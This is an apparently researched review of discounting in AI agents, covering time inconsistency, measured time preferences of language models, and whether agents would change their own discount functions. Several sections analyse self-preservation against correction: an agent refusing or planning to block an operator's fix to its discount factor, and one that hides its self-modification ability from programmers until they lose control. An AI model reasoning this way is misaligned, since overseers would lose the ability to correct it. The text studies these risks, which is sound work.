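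| Rewards at steps 1, 2, 3 | Value at step one | Value of the remainder at step two |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The agent must decide at step one whether to take the 4. If it takes the 1 instead, it chooses between the last two rows at step two. A naive agent passes up the 4 because it plans on the bottom row, but at step two it switches to the middle row, which is worth 5 by its original weights. A foresighted agent sees that its later self will choose the middle row, so it takes the 4.

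Foresight can also lead an agent to restrict its own options. Lattimore and Hutter describe a recovering alcoholic who pours his drink away in the morning because he knows he becomes short-sighted in the evening. An agent that can rewrite itself might go further and replace the discount function its later selves will use.

Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent as a series of players, one for each step, each choosing a single action and judging the outcome by its own discount weights. A policy is a sub-game perfect equilibrium if, whatever has happened so far, no player would gain by changing its action while the others keep to theirs. In a game with a last step, one can find such a policy by working backwards. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one also exists in the endless games they study.

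An agent's equilibrium behaviour may not maximize any single discounted sum. Suppose the tempting 3 in the middle row were only a 1. The later self would then wait for the bottom row, so the agent at step one would pass up the 4. The agent therefore chooses "4, 0, 0" over "1, 1, 3" with the temptation present and does the reverse without it, although it never gives in to the temptation in either case. No fixed set of weights can produce both choices, so anyone inferring the agent's discount function from its choices would get contradictory answers.

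A harder problem is that the game can have several equilibria. The two-step postponer's game has exactly two, one in which the agent cashes in at odd steps and one in which it cashes in at even steps. Both are equilibria because a player does better to cash in now if it expects its successor to wait, and to wait if it expects its successor to cash in. The odd-step equilibrium yields 1/2 and the even-step equilibrium yields 2/3.

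Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first player could choose between the equilibria, since it moves first, and would do best to wait for the 2/3. But the player at step two can reason the same way and would rather have the 3/4 at step three. If it waits for that, the agent is back to postponing for ever. Which equilibrium the agent reaches depends on what each self expects the next to do, as well as on its preferences. Lattimore and Hutter call the question surprisingly understudied and count it as another reason to use time-consistent discounting from the outset. Foresight also requires the agent to know exactly how it will discount at every later age.

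### Simulated agents

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested several discount functions in a working agent. The agent had full knowledge of its environment, so ignorance couldn't explain its choices. At every step it could take an immediate reward of 4 and return to the start, or move along a path that gave no reward until the sixth step, then gave 1,000. Each run lasted 200 steps. The agent planned by Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions by sampling possible futures. The researchers counted a change of plan whenever the agent's action differed from the one it had planned a step earlier.

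| Discount function | Setting | Reported behaviour | Total reward | Changes of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γ from 0.1 to 0.4 | always takes the 4 | 792 | 0 |
| Exponential | γ = 0.5 | switches erratically | – | 0 |
| Exponential | γ from 0.6 to 1 | always goes for the 1,000 | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | κ from 1 to 1.6 | always takes the 4 | 792 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | κ = 1.8 | plans to go for the 1,000, takes the 4 | 792 | 200 |
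| Hyperbolic | κ from 2 to 3 | always goes for the 1,000 | 33,000 | 0 |
| Power | β = 1.01 | takes the 4 for about 100 steps, then increasingly goes for the 1,000 | 15,412 | 0 |

The hyperbolic agent with κ = 1.8 procrastinated. At every step it planned to take the reward of 4 once more and then set out for the reward of 1,000, but it never went for the larger reward. The power-discounting agent became more far-sighted with age, as the theory predicts.

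The parameter settings at which these behaviours appeared are much less trustworthy. A larger κ means steeper discounting, so the hyperbolic agent should become less patient as κ rises, but Lamont and colleagues report the opposite. The values themselves don't fit either. At κ = 1.8, a reward of 1,000 five steps away is worth 100, while taking the 4 six times is worth about 8, so an accurate planner would head for the 1,000 at once. The power-discounting agent should also have gone for the 1,000 from the first step, and the exponential agent should have switched at γ of about 0.36. The tree search or the code must account for part of what the agents did.

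Hyperbolic weights can still cause procrastination in this environment, but only with a larger κ. At κ = 10, with the ten-step planning horizon used in the hyperbolic runs, setting out now is worth 19.8, while taking the reward of 4 before setting out is worth 20.5. The agent faces the same choice at the next step, so one that calculated perfectly would collect 4 per step forever instead of an average of 167.

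### Declining rates that come from uncertainty

A discount rate that falls with delay can be correct. Exponential weights are usually justified by a constant chance of the run ending or by a fixed interest rate, and both justifications assume that the agent knows the rate.

Peter Sozou worked out in 1998 how an agent should discount when it doesn't know the hazard rate it faces. Suppose the hazard is a constant λ, so the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt). The agent should weight a reward at time t by the average of e^(−λt) over the values of λ it considers possible. If its beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean κ, that average is exactly 1/(1 + κt), the hyperbolic function. Just two possible values of λ produce roughly the same pattern. If the risk per step is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, the first step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 5.5%, but a further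 step after fifty reduces it by only 1.1%, because in nearly all the cases where the agent is still running by then, the risk is 1%.

Martin Weitzman made the corresponding argument about interest rates in the same year. Suppose the right rate for the coming century is equally likely to be 1% or 7% a year. The weight of a benefit 100 years away is 0.370 at 1% and 0.001 at 7%, which averages 0.185. A constant rate of 1.7% would give the same weight, while the average rate of 4% would give 0.020, about a ninth as much. For distant dates, almost all of the average weight comes from the lowest rate one takes seriously.

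An agent with this kind of uncertainty has no reason to reverse its plans, because survival is evidence about the hazard. Suppose the agent in the opening example discounts only because it may not survive, and κ = 0.2 describes its initial beliefs. After surviving for 30 days, it should think the hazard is probably low, and its κ falls to 0.2/7, or about 0.029. The 110 tomorrow is then worth 106.9, so it waits as planned. Its weights at day 30 are the original weights for the remaining dates multiplied by 7, which satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition. The agent reverses its plan only if it resets κ to 0.2 each day, ignoring the evidence from its survival. An engineer could easily make this mistake by choosing a hyperbolic function for good reasons and then measuring delay from the current step each time.

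Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson's *Myopia and Discounting* shows that a perfectly patient agent can appear to discount future rewards. The agent estimates these rewards by running noisy but unbiased simulations and combining the results with its prior expectations. The noisier the simulation, the more the agent relies on the prior. If the prior average is zero and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, the agent's estimate is on average the true value multiplied by 1/(1 + αt), where α is the noise variance per step divided by the variance of the prior. The agent therefore chooses as if it discounted hyperbolically, although it would value a reward it was certain of equally at any date.

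This agent also reverses its choices, but it doesn't want to bind its later selves, because they will forecast more accurately than it does. It appears more patient when it has relevant experience or more time to think. It needs better forecasts rather than a different discount function. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) points out that discounting that varies at random can also produce reversals. So a reversal alone doesn't show that an agent has a hyperbolic discount function.

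### Measured time preferences of language models

Engineers don't normally write down a discount function for how a large language model should trade off outcomes in the world, so researchers try to infer one from its answers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the sum at which a model was indifferent between the two options, and used $1,000 divided by that sum as the weight for that delay.

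A hyperbolic curve closely fitted the discount weights of GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, while an exponential curve fitted them badly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale and the exponential fit got worse. The main analysis excludes models whose answers produced no consistent curve.

*Utility Engineering* takes this as a sign that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape alone doesn't show that. A hyperbolic curve with κ = 1 per month gives a reward five years away a weight of 1.6%, while an exponential curve that falls by 1% a month gives it 55%. The experiment also doesn't test for reversals, since one option was always immediate. A test would have to offer a choice between two delayed sums, then offer it again with both sums closer.

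*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) measured how steeply models discount, using a standard 27-item questionnaire for people. The steepness, κ, was below 0.005 per day for the models and about 0.013 for humans, so the models discounted three to eight times less steeply. At these values, a reward 100 days away keeps at least 67% of its weight for a model and 43% for a person. Asking the models to reason step by step made a model with 4 billion parameters less patient and one with 8 billion more patient, so the measured steepness depends on the prompt.

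In other experiments, models' choices showed little regularity. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, told twelve models to be future-oriented or present-oriented and asked at what point they would switch to a later payment. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini, two models trained to reason before answering, shifted strongly in the instructed direction. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, Llama 3 8B's answers to the same question varied widely, and GPT-4o sometimes discounted more steeply when told to think of the future. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models didn't become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting rose. *EconEvals* (2025) calculates an implied interest rate only for models whose choices are consistent enough. It separately tests whether a model can apply a given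 interest rate, which helps distinguish impatience from poor arithmetic.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes that distinction in a statistical model of choice, with separate terms for discounting later consequences, failing to plan far enough to consider them, choosing noisily among the options, and repeating earlier actions. Fitting a simple discount curve to the same choices would attribute all of these to time preference.

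The evidence that these answers predict behaviour is weak. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows economists' distinction between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices show, and expects the two to diverge in language models as they do in people. The money questions fall between the two, because the model makes a choice but never has to wait for anything. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models gave the answer with the highest measured utility to more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. That is well above chance, but the questions tested single replies rather than behaviour over a long task.

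Small models did poorly on the most direct test of whether time preferences carry over. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B, a small open model, $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. Without a deadline, its preference stayed the same when they swapped the order of the options. When they added a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option could meet, it chose the ten-year option about half the time, depending mostly on which option came first. Among 29 other models, only frontier models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family chose correctly at least 95% of the time, and the smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons. If a model's time preference doesn't hold when a deadline is added, a discount rate fitted to its answers is weak evidence of how it would act as an agent over thousands of steps.

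## Whether an agent would change its own discount function

An agent that can rewrite itself could correct a mistaken discount function if it wanted to. The usual argument that it wouldn't want to comes from *The Basic AI Drives*, by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007). An agent chooses actions that serve its present goals. Changing those goals would make its later selves work towards something else, which is nearly always a bad outcome by its present goals, so the agent leaves its goals alone and stops others from changing them. *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, gives the example of a chess-playing robot that would resist being made to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. The same reasoning applies to the discount function, because it is part of what the agent wants.

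Omohundro lists three exceptions in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An agent's utility function, the rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them, might refer to its own stored copy, for example by rewarding the agent for setting that copy to zero. The function might take up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. Or the agent might deter attacks by adding a desire for revenge that its opponents can see. The 2013 page adds that a very poor system might accept payment for changing its goals. Bargains like these could involve discounting too. An agent with γ = 0.9 might install γ = 0.99 to get long contracts that others would sign only with partners they could see were patient. It would still use the old factor to judge the contracts when deciding whether to make the change.

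### Three ways to judge a modification

Everitt and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into theorems and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate modifications in a particular way. An agent has to score the future by some utility function, either its current one or the one it is about to install. It also has to predict who will choose its later actions, its current policy or the new one. They define three kinds of agent:

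| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects later actions to come from | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | either policy | seeks it |
| Ignorant | its current utility function | its current policy | indifferent |
| Realistic | its current utility function | the policy it will have then | avoids harmful changes |

In one example, a hedonistic agent plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Because the agent evaluates the future with whatever utility function it will have then, this guarantees it the highest possible value, 1/(1−γ), so making the replacement is an optimal policy. After that, it has no reason to play good chess. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep receiving this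 utility, and may be hard to stop.

The model of Everitt and colleagues doesn't let agents edit γ directly. A hedonistic agent that could edit γ, and judged the result by the new γ, would raise it, since a larger discount factor makes the same rewards add up to more. This would correct a γ that was too low, but it would also push γ above any true discount factor below 1.

An ignorant agent wrongly predicts that its current policy will keep choosing its actions, whatever changes it makes to itself. It therefore rates two plans equally if they differ only in those changes. It might set its discount factor to any number, or damage its own circuits, without foreseeing any harm. Designers who assume that an agent's actions can't affect the agent itself will typically build an ignorant agent.

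A realistic agent foresees what its new policy would do and judges the result by its current goals. Everitt and colleagues proved that self-modification is harmless for such an agent if its initial policy is optimal and its rewards and beliefs are modification-independent. Every policy it later installs will then also choose optimal actions by the original utility function, because installing a worse successor would itself be a suboptimal choice.

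The agent can still make harmless changes, such as installing faster code that behaves the same way. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a new policy might behave badly in situations the agent will never meet. "Harmless" means harmless by the agent's initial goals and its own discount factor, so the theorem doesn't protect against an error in either.

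### Hibbard's proposition

An earlier result mentions discounting explicitly. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, considers an agent that chooses both an action and its next policy at every step. He concludes that it won't choose to modify its utility function or its temporal discount, under three assumptions:

- The discount factor is constant.
- The environment can neither read nor write the agent's program.
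- The agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

The proof is by contradiction. If switching to another policy were strictly better, the other policy would do better than the current one after at least one observation. But the current policy by definition picks the best available action and successor after every observation, so no policy can do better.

Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard shows only that some optimal policy does not modify itself. Ignorant agents also have such a policy, but they have other optimal policies that lead them to modify themselves harmfully. Hibbard's third assumption hides this problem by forbidding self-modification when it is only as good as staying the same. The theorem for realistic agents doesn't need this rule, because any policy they install must be as good as the one they had.

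The second assumption rules out the agent that becomes patient to win contracts, because that agent's partners have to read its program. The first assumption matters more here. Hibbard's general framework permits any discount function with a finite sum, but he uses a constant discount factor when he turns to self-modification because his recursive formulas need one. His proposition therefore doesn't cover agents with hyperbolic discounting or a moving horizon.

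### A time-consistent agent keeps its mistake

Suppose an agent discounts with γ = 0.9 when the true factor is 0.99. One step from now, it will face the irreversible choice between seven steps of early reward and endless later reward. Before then, it can replace its discount factor with the true one without giving up any reward.

A realistic agent predicts that its corrected self would wait for the later rewards. It refuses the correction because waiting would lower the value it expects by 0.39 under its current discount weights, even though refusing lowers the value by 85.5 under the true weights. Making the agent more intelligent doesn't help, because it already forecasts both outcomes correctly.

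Telling the agent that its designers meant to use 0.99 doesn't help either, unless its goals already give weight to what they meant. Otherwise the agent learns a new fact, but its goals stay the same. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that if designers specify the initial utility function wrongly and later try to change it, a realistic agent will resist.

The agent resists a correction to its discount factor only when the correction would change its choices, which is also when the correction could be useful. If no crossing point lies between 0.9 and 0.99 in its environment, the same policy is optimal under both factors, and the agent is indifferent between them.

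### What the agent would pay to prevent a correction

An agent that opposes a correction may still not think it worth much effort to stop it. Suppose its operators will correct its discount factor in T steps, whatever happens in the meantime, unless it acts now. Preventing the correction can affect only the rewards from then on. Everitt and colleagues note that the discounted value of everything after the first T steps can vary by at most

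γ^T/(1−γ)

so the agent would give up no more than this amount of present value to prevent the correction. With γ = 0.9 and T = 100, the limit is 0.00027, out of a maximum value of 10.

| γ | Maximum value | Limit at T = 10 | Limit at T = 100 | Limit at T = 1,000 | Notice needed before the limit falls below one full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.5 | 0.00027 | about 10⁻⁴⁵ | 22 steps |
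| 0.99 | 100 | 90 | 37 | 0.0043 | 459 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 990 | 905 | 368 | 6,905 steps |

The worst environment nearly reaches this limit. If an agent with γ = 0.9 will be replaced by one with γ = 0.99, the new agent might give up full reward for 68 steps to get full reward afterwards. Under the original agent's discounting, this loses about 99.8% of the value available from the moment of replacement.

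Despite these small numbers, the agent may still block the correction if doing so requires no loss of reward. The numbers limit only how much reward it would give up, and they assume it must do so now. If the agent can wait until ten steps before the correction, it will then give up as much as 3.5 in reward to stop it, and since it is time-consistent, it can plan this from the start. Giving 100 steps' notice is useful only if the agent has no way to resist later at a small loss of reward.

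### Agents that gain by binding their later selves

A time-inconsistent agent has a reason to modify itself even if nothing in its environment can detect the change, because some of its later choices will be wrong by its current discount weights. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, compare this to Omohundro's exception for conflicts between agents, treating the agent's later selves as the other agents.

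Suppose an agent gives a reward t days away the weight 1/(1+t), and on Tuesday it will choose between a reward of 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it wants to wait. On Tuesday it will value the 30 at only 15, so it will take the 16 unless something prevents it. On Monday it would therefore sacrifice up to 2 units of reward to make its later self wait.

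Miller and Yampolskiy propose that the agent install the weight 1/(1+t+m), where m is the time since the modification. On Tuesday, m is 1, so the weights are still 1/2 for the 16 and 1/3 for the 30. The later self values them at 8 and 10, as the agent did on Monday, and waits for the 30. The new weights are tied to calendar dates and no longer depend only on how far away the reward is.

People often say that a hyperbolic agent able to rewrite itself would become exponential. Two more choices show why this is wrong. Suppose the agent modifies itself on day 0 and will face each choice on the day the earlier reward becomes available:

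| Choice | Values on day 0 | What the agent wants | An exponential successor agrees if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on day 1 or 14 on day 2 | 5.00 and 4.67 | the 10 | γ is below 0.714 |
| 10 on day 10 or 11 on day 11 | 0.909 and 0.917 | the 11 | γ is above 0.909 |

No value of γ meets both conditions, and neither does any other function of delay alone, because both choices depend on how much less weight a reward gets when it is one day away than when it is immediate. The date-based weights lead to the right choice in both cases. An agent that installed an exponential function would give up something it wants and gain nothing.

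The claim is partly true. If the agent's design forces it to measure every delay from the present, only an exponential function removes all possible reversals, although it won't preserve the agent's original preferences. Part of the disagreement may be about words. *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* treats measuring time in absolute years, instead of years from now, as the key feature of exponential discounting. By that definition, one could call the modified agent exponential, but its discount rate would still change every year.

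Unlike an exponential agent, which is equally patient at every age, the modified hyperbolic agent becomes more patient over time. In *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, abramdemski (2012) describes the modification as fixing the hyperbola to one point in time, so that discounting flattens over the rest of the agent's life. After 99 days, the agent values a reward 100 days away half as much as an immediate one. Before the modification, it gave half weight to a reward one day away.

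The agent has made itself time-consistent, but this may not solve the problem its designers care about. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.99 per day. The modified agent's factor for a one-day delay starts at 0.5, reaches 0.99 on day 98 and keeps rising, so it discounts one-day delays too steeply before that date and too little after it. Because it is now time-consistent, the agent has no further reason to change its discount function.

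The result also depends on when the agent becomes able to modify itself. If this happens on day 50, the agent will lock in a hyperbolic discount function that measures delays from day 50, and the preferences of its earlier selves will be lost. abramdemski suggests that people, who can't bind their later selves so easily, might instead resolve the conflict with those selves by accepting that they will always discount as they do now. They could then end up with almost any constant discount rate. This idea is speculative, and abramdemski doubts part of the psychology behind it in the comments.

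Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an agent might not rewrite its discount function even if it would gain by doing so. Its creators may have blocked such changes, or it may dislike changing itself. It may want to hide the ability from its programmers until they can no longer control it. It may also find other ways to bind its later self, such as reducing that self's intelligence, resources or information. A weakened later self might follow its predecessor's instructions because it knew its predecessor could reason better. This could work for a simple plan, but Miller and Yampolskiy say it is dangerous if the later self meets a situation the instructions don't cover.

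### The agent with a moving horizon

Suppose an agent has a moving horizon of N = 5 steps, so at step 1 it counts rewards from steps 1 to 5, and at step 2 it counts rewards from steps 2 to 6. At step 2 it must choose between a reward of 0.5 at step 5 and a reward of 1 at step 6. It will choose the reward of 1 at that point, but at step 1 it would prefer the 0.5 because it gives no weight to rewards at step 6.

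An agent that looks five steps ahead can enforce its current preferences by making its next self look only four steps ahead. That self will want its successor to look three steps ahead, and so on down to one. This turns the moving horizon into a fixed end date. From step 6 onwards, every reward has zero weight, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another.

Agents with different discount functions therefore make different modifications, although all of them want their next self to give each date the same relative weight that they give it now:

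| Weight now for a reward t steps away | Weight it wants its next self to use, up to scale | Effect over time |
|---|---|---|
| γ^t | γ^t | no change |
| 1/(1+t) | 1/(2+t) | becomes more patient |
| 1 for the next N steps, then 0 | 1 for the next N−1 steps, then 0 | stops caring after a fixed date |

This is Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency, which the agent now imposes on itself. An agent that discounts exponentially already meets this condition, so it has no time inconsistency to correct.

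The shrinking horizon is harmful in some environments and helpful in others. If the true preferences don't discount, the agent can lose everything after step N, while an unmodified agent would have kept working. But the two-step agent that postpones forever would benefit. At step 1 it would install a one-step horizon, and its next self would collect the 2/3 instead of waiting again.

### People who invest in patience

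*The Endogenous Determination of Time Preference* (Becker and Mulligan, 1997) presents an economic model in which a consumer deliberately lowers the rate at which they discount future utility. The consumer has to spend something now to do this, and how much is worth spending depends on circumstances such as wealth and life expectancy. Dioikitopoulos and Kalyvitis (2010) describe this spending as "future-oriented capital", which includes health and education.

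For example, a person will have an enjoyment of 1 this year and 2 next year, and gives next year half weight, for a total of 2. They can raise next year's weight to 0.8 by giving up 0.3 of this year's enjoyment. They should refuse, because at the original weight the total falls to 0.7 + 1 = 1.7. The investment seems worthwhile only when the total is calculated with the new weight, which gives 0.7 + 1.6 = 2.3.

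Becker and Mulligan's consumer, like a hedonistic agent, uses the first calculation and gives the future the weight it will have after the investment. A realistic agent uses the second, so the model doesn't contradict the preservation result. The model may still be a sensible description of people. If someone gives next year a low weight because they find it hard to imagine, imagining it better corrects a forecast without changing their underlying preference.

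The evidence on schooling doesn't settle which description is right. Dioikitopoulos and Kalyvitis cite a Danish study in which highly educated adults had discount rates about two-thirds as high as those of less educated adults, and a study of Ugandan villages in which an extra year of school lowered the rate. But patient people may also choose to stay in school longer. Even where schooling makes people more patient, that may be a side effect. They may go to school for the higher income, which can make school worthwhile at their old discount rate.

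### Learning systems that tune their own discount factor

Some reinforcement learning systems adjust γ while they train. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, started from the observation that a lower factor often gives better results early in training, even when the task calls for a long horizon. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It updates the agent's neural network on a batch of experience, using the current γ.
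2. It tests the updated agent on new experience, using a fixed reference factor γ′.
3. It calculates how a small change in γ at step 1 would have changed the test result, and moves γ in the direction that improves it.

In a small demonstration, the algorithm learned to predict rewards in a chain that alternated between a steady 0.1 and random noise averaging zero. It could set a separate γ for each state, and γ′ was 1. It learned a high γ where the reward was steady and a low γ where the reward was random, which cut the noise out of the predictions. On 57 Atari games, the method achieved the best published results at the time.

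Most systems of this kind tested γ after a single update of the network, but *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites work that got better results by using several updates. In *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022) found a more serious problem. The test at step 2 needs an estimate of later rewards discounted at γ′, but existing systems reused the agent's own estimates, which it had learned with γ. When γ was too low, these estimates were also too low, which made short-sighted policies look better than they were.

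Bonnet and colleagues tried the method on a toy problem that requires a long enough horizon. Starting from γ = 0.95, the standard versions failed to raise γ and settled on a short-sighted policy. With values based on γ′, the same methods raised γ and solved the task. In the game Snake, starting from γ = 0.8, both versions eventually reached the maximum score, but the corrected version raised γ faster and learned sooner.

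These systems can correct γ because the tuning rule uses γ′, not γ, to decide whether to change it. The agent and its tuning rule together pursue rewards discounted at γ′, and γ is a setting that helps them do so. In the toy problem, the correction went in the wrong direction once the test included estimates based on γ, which shows how easily this separation can break down.

The preservation result applies to γ′ rather than γ. The algorithm never changes γ′, and Xu and colleagues say it should ideally represent the agent's true objective, but in practice one picks a reasonable value. If that value is wrong, the system will tune γ to serve the wrong objective. The agents in these experiments don't plan around the tuning. A realistic agent that understood the tuning and still judged everything by γ would have a reason to interfere with it.

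## Why steeper discounting makes self-modification more harmful

Suppose full reward is available at every step, and an agent can replace its planning program with one that works equally well for 100 steps and then earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, the agent values the rewards it would lose at 0.00027 out of a maximum of 10. With γ = 0.99, it values them at 37 out of 100. A perfect optimizer refuses the replacement in both cases because it rejects any loss, however small. But real agents make errors, and one that misjudges values by 0.001 could easily accept the replacement at γ = 0.9, though it would clearly see that the replacement was worse at γ = 0.99.

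### Agents with a small tolerance

Tětek and colleagues model such an agent as an ε-optimizer, whose choices are worth at most ε less than the best available choice by its own discounted valuation. At ε = 0, it is a perfect optimizer. The shortfall can have any cause, such as a search that stops too early or a random choice between options that look about equally good.

The analysis uses the self-modification model of Everitt and colleagues, in which each action also names the policy that will choose the next action. A name can be, for example, the text of a computer program. Not every policy can have a name, because a policy assigns an action to each history, histories include the names the agent has picked, and there are always more ways to assign actions to a set of names than there are names in the set. The agent can install any named policy at any step.

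The value of an action therefore includes everything the chosen successor will do. An agent can earn the full reward now and still choose badly if the successor it picks will miss later rewards.

### How a small tolerance permits a large loss

Theorem 7 of Tětek and colleagues concerns an agent that is an ε-optimizer at the very start, before anything has happened. Its rewards and beliefs must be modification-independent. From step t on, the policy then in charge can fall short of the best by an expected amount of at most

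min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ) )

To prove the bound, suppose the policy in charge at step t will earn δ less than it could, counting from step t. At step 1 this loss is t−1 steps away, so it counts for only γ^(t−1)·δ. The agent's choice at step 1 led to the loss, and that choice was worth at most ε less than the best one, so γ^(t−1)·δ is at most ε. Dividing by γ^(t−1) gives δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1), which is the first term. The second term is the maximum value, which is the most any agent can lose.

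With ε = 0.01, the largest possible losses are:

| Step | γ = 0.9 (maximum 10) | γ = 0.99 (maximum 100) | γ = 0.999 (maximum 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| 67 | 10 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| 500 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.016 |
| 918 | 10 | 100 | 0.025 |
| 11,509 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The agent with γ = 0.9 may have lost everything by step 67, when the other two can have lost very little at most. The agent with γ = 0.99 could lose everything by step 918, and the agent with γ = 0.999 could do so only after more than 11,000 steps.

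The second half of the theorem compares the agent's current policy with its initial one. In any situation where the initial policy would still be within ε of the best, restoring it loses at most ε and may regain far more. An operator who kept a copy of the initial policy could therefore restore it at little risk, at least by the agent's own values and beliefs.

### An agent that stops earning at step 67

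Tětek and colleagues show that the bound is nearly exact by constructing an agent that comes close to it. At every step, the agent takes either action 1, which earns the full reward, or action 0, which earns nothing. Nothing is uncertain, and no action has later effects.

The agent has a numbered series of policies, each of which names the next as its successor. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the first 66 policies take action 1 and the rest take action 0, so the agent earns the full reward for 66 steps and then nothing forever. Discounted to the first step, the missing rewards total 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is within the tolerance ε. If the agent stopped earning one step sooner, they would total about 0.0106 and exceed it.

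Anyone monitoring this agent's rewards would see a perfect record until step 67, but the loss in the theorem counts future rewards, so it starts to grow well before then. At step 60 the agent has seven rewards left, worth 5.2 of a possible 10, so its policy falls short by 4.8 even though it has never taken a wrong action in the world. The theorem's bound at that step is 5.0. Tětek and colleagues prove that the loss in their construction is always at least γ times the bound, and equals the bound once the agent has no rewards left.

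### Why the steepness sets the speed

The possible loss is proportional to ε/γ^(t−1), so it doubles once per discounting half-life, which is about seven steps at γ = 0.9 and 693 steps at γ = 0.999.

Part of the gap between the agents in the table comes from using the same tolerance at every discount rate. A tolerance of 0.01 is 0.1% of the maximum value at γ = 0.9 but only 0.001% at γ = 0.999, so the more patient agent also starts out more accurate. Setting the tolerance as a share of the maximum value would make the comparison fairer. The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes this kind of adjustment by measuring shortfalls per time step, because total value often grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

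If the tolerance is a share s of the maximum value, the agent can lose everything once γ^(t−1) has fallen to s. That takes log₂(1/s) half-lives, whatever γ is. For a tolerance of 0.1%, it takes about ten:

| γ | Good steps before total loss, ε = 0.01 | The same in half-lives | Good steps before total loss, ε = 0.1% of maximum | The same in half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 | 10.0 | 66 | 10.0 |
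| 0.99 | 917 | 13.3 | 688 | 10.0 |
| 0.999 | 11,508 | 16.6 | 6,905 | 10.0 |

Steeper discounting makes the agent deteriorate sooner, but not by more in the end. The time the deterioration takes is proportional to the half-life. For an agent that acts once a second, ten half-lives are about a minute at γ = 0.9 and nearly two hours at γ = 0.999.

Greater accuracy helps surprisingly little. Cutting the tolerance tenfold postpones total loss of reward by only 22 steps at γ = 0.9, by 229 at γ = 0.99 and by 2,301 at γ = 0.999. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. An agent whose only flaw was an inability to distinguish values closer than one part in 10¹⁶ could still overlook a total loss of reward that began after 350 steps at γ = 0.9, or 3,666 steps at γ = 0.99.

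In slides on the paper, Tětek and colleagues call exponential discounting "the culprit". More precisely, it is responsible for how fast a distant loss shrinks. Other discount functions can also shrink the loss below the tolerance, but they don't have to shrink it by the same percentage at every step.

### Why the bound holds only on average

The theorem limits the expected loss, averaged over everything the agent thinks it might observe. In a single run, the agent can still lose almost everything at the second step, however small its tolerance.

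Tětek and colleagues show this with an agent that receives one of two signals at the first step. The rare signal has probability ε(1−γ), which is 0.001 when ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. The agent then chooses between an action that brings the full reward at every later step and one that brings no reward from then on. At the first step, the agent installs a policy that chooses correctly after the common signal and wrongly after the rare one. Discounted to the first step, the wrong choice loses 9 in reward, but it has only a 0.001 chance of happening, so the expected loss is 0.009. This is within the tolerance ε, yet an agent that sees the rare signal loses all future reward.

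As printed, the example has the agent take the ruinous action after the common signal. The agent would then lose almost 9 in expectation, so the two signals must have been swapped.

The averaging also uses the agent's own beliefs. If the signal it considers rare actually comes up half the time, the agent faces ruin half the time, even though it calculated that the risk was well within its tolerance. An agent that is slightly careless about unlikely events and wrong about which events are unlikely can therefore do much worse than one would expect from the theorem, and in this example γ has little effect on the outcome.

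### Errors that don't grow

Tětek and colleagues compare imperfect choice with three errors that even a perfect optimizer can make: it may be wrong about how good outcomes are, how the world works, or how to discount.

An agent that misjudges every reward by up to ε can lose up to 2ε/(1−γ), which is a fraction 2ε of the maximum value. Suppose two actions truly earn 1 and 0.98 per step, but the agent believes that both earn 0.99. It is then indifferent between them, so it may take the worse one forever and lose 2% of the maximum.

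An error of ε in its beliefs means that, after any history and action, the probability it assigns to any set of next observations is off by at most ε. Small errors of this kind compound over a long forecast. The chance that the future the agent expects and the real one have parted company within t steps can be as high as 1 − (1−ε)^t. Weighting this by the discount function gives a largest possible loss of

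2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε))

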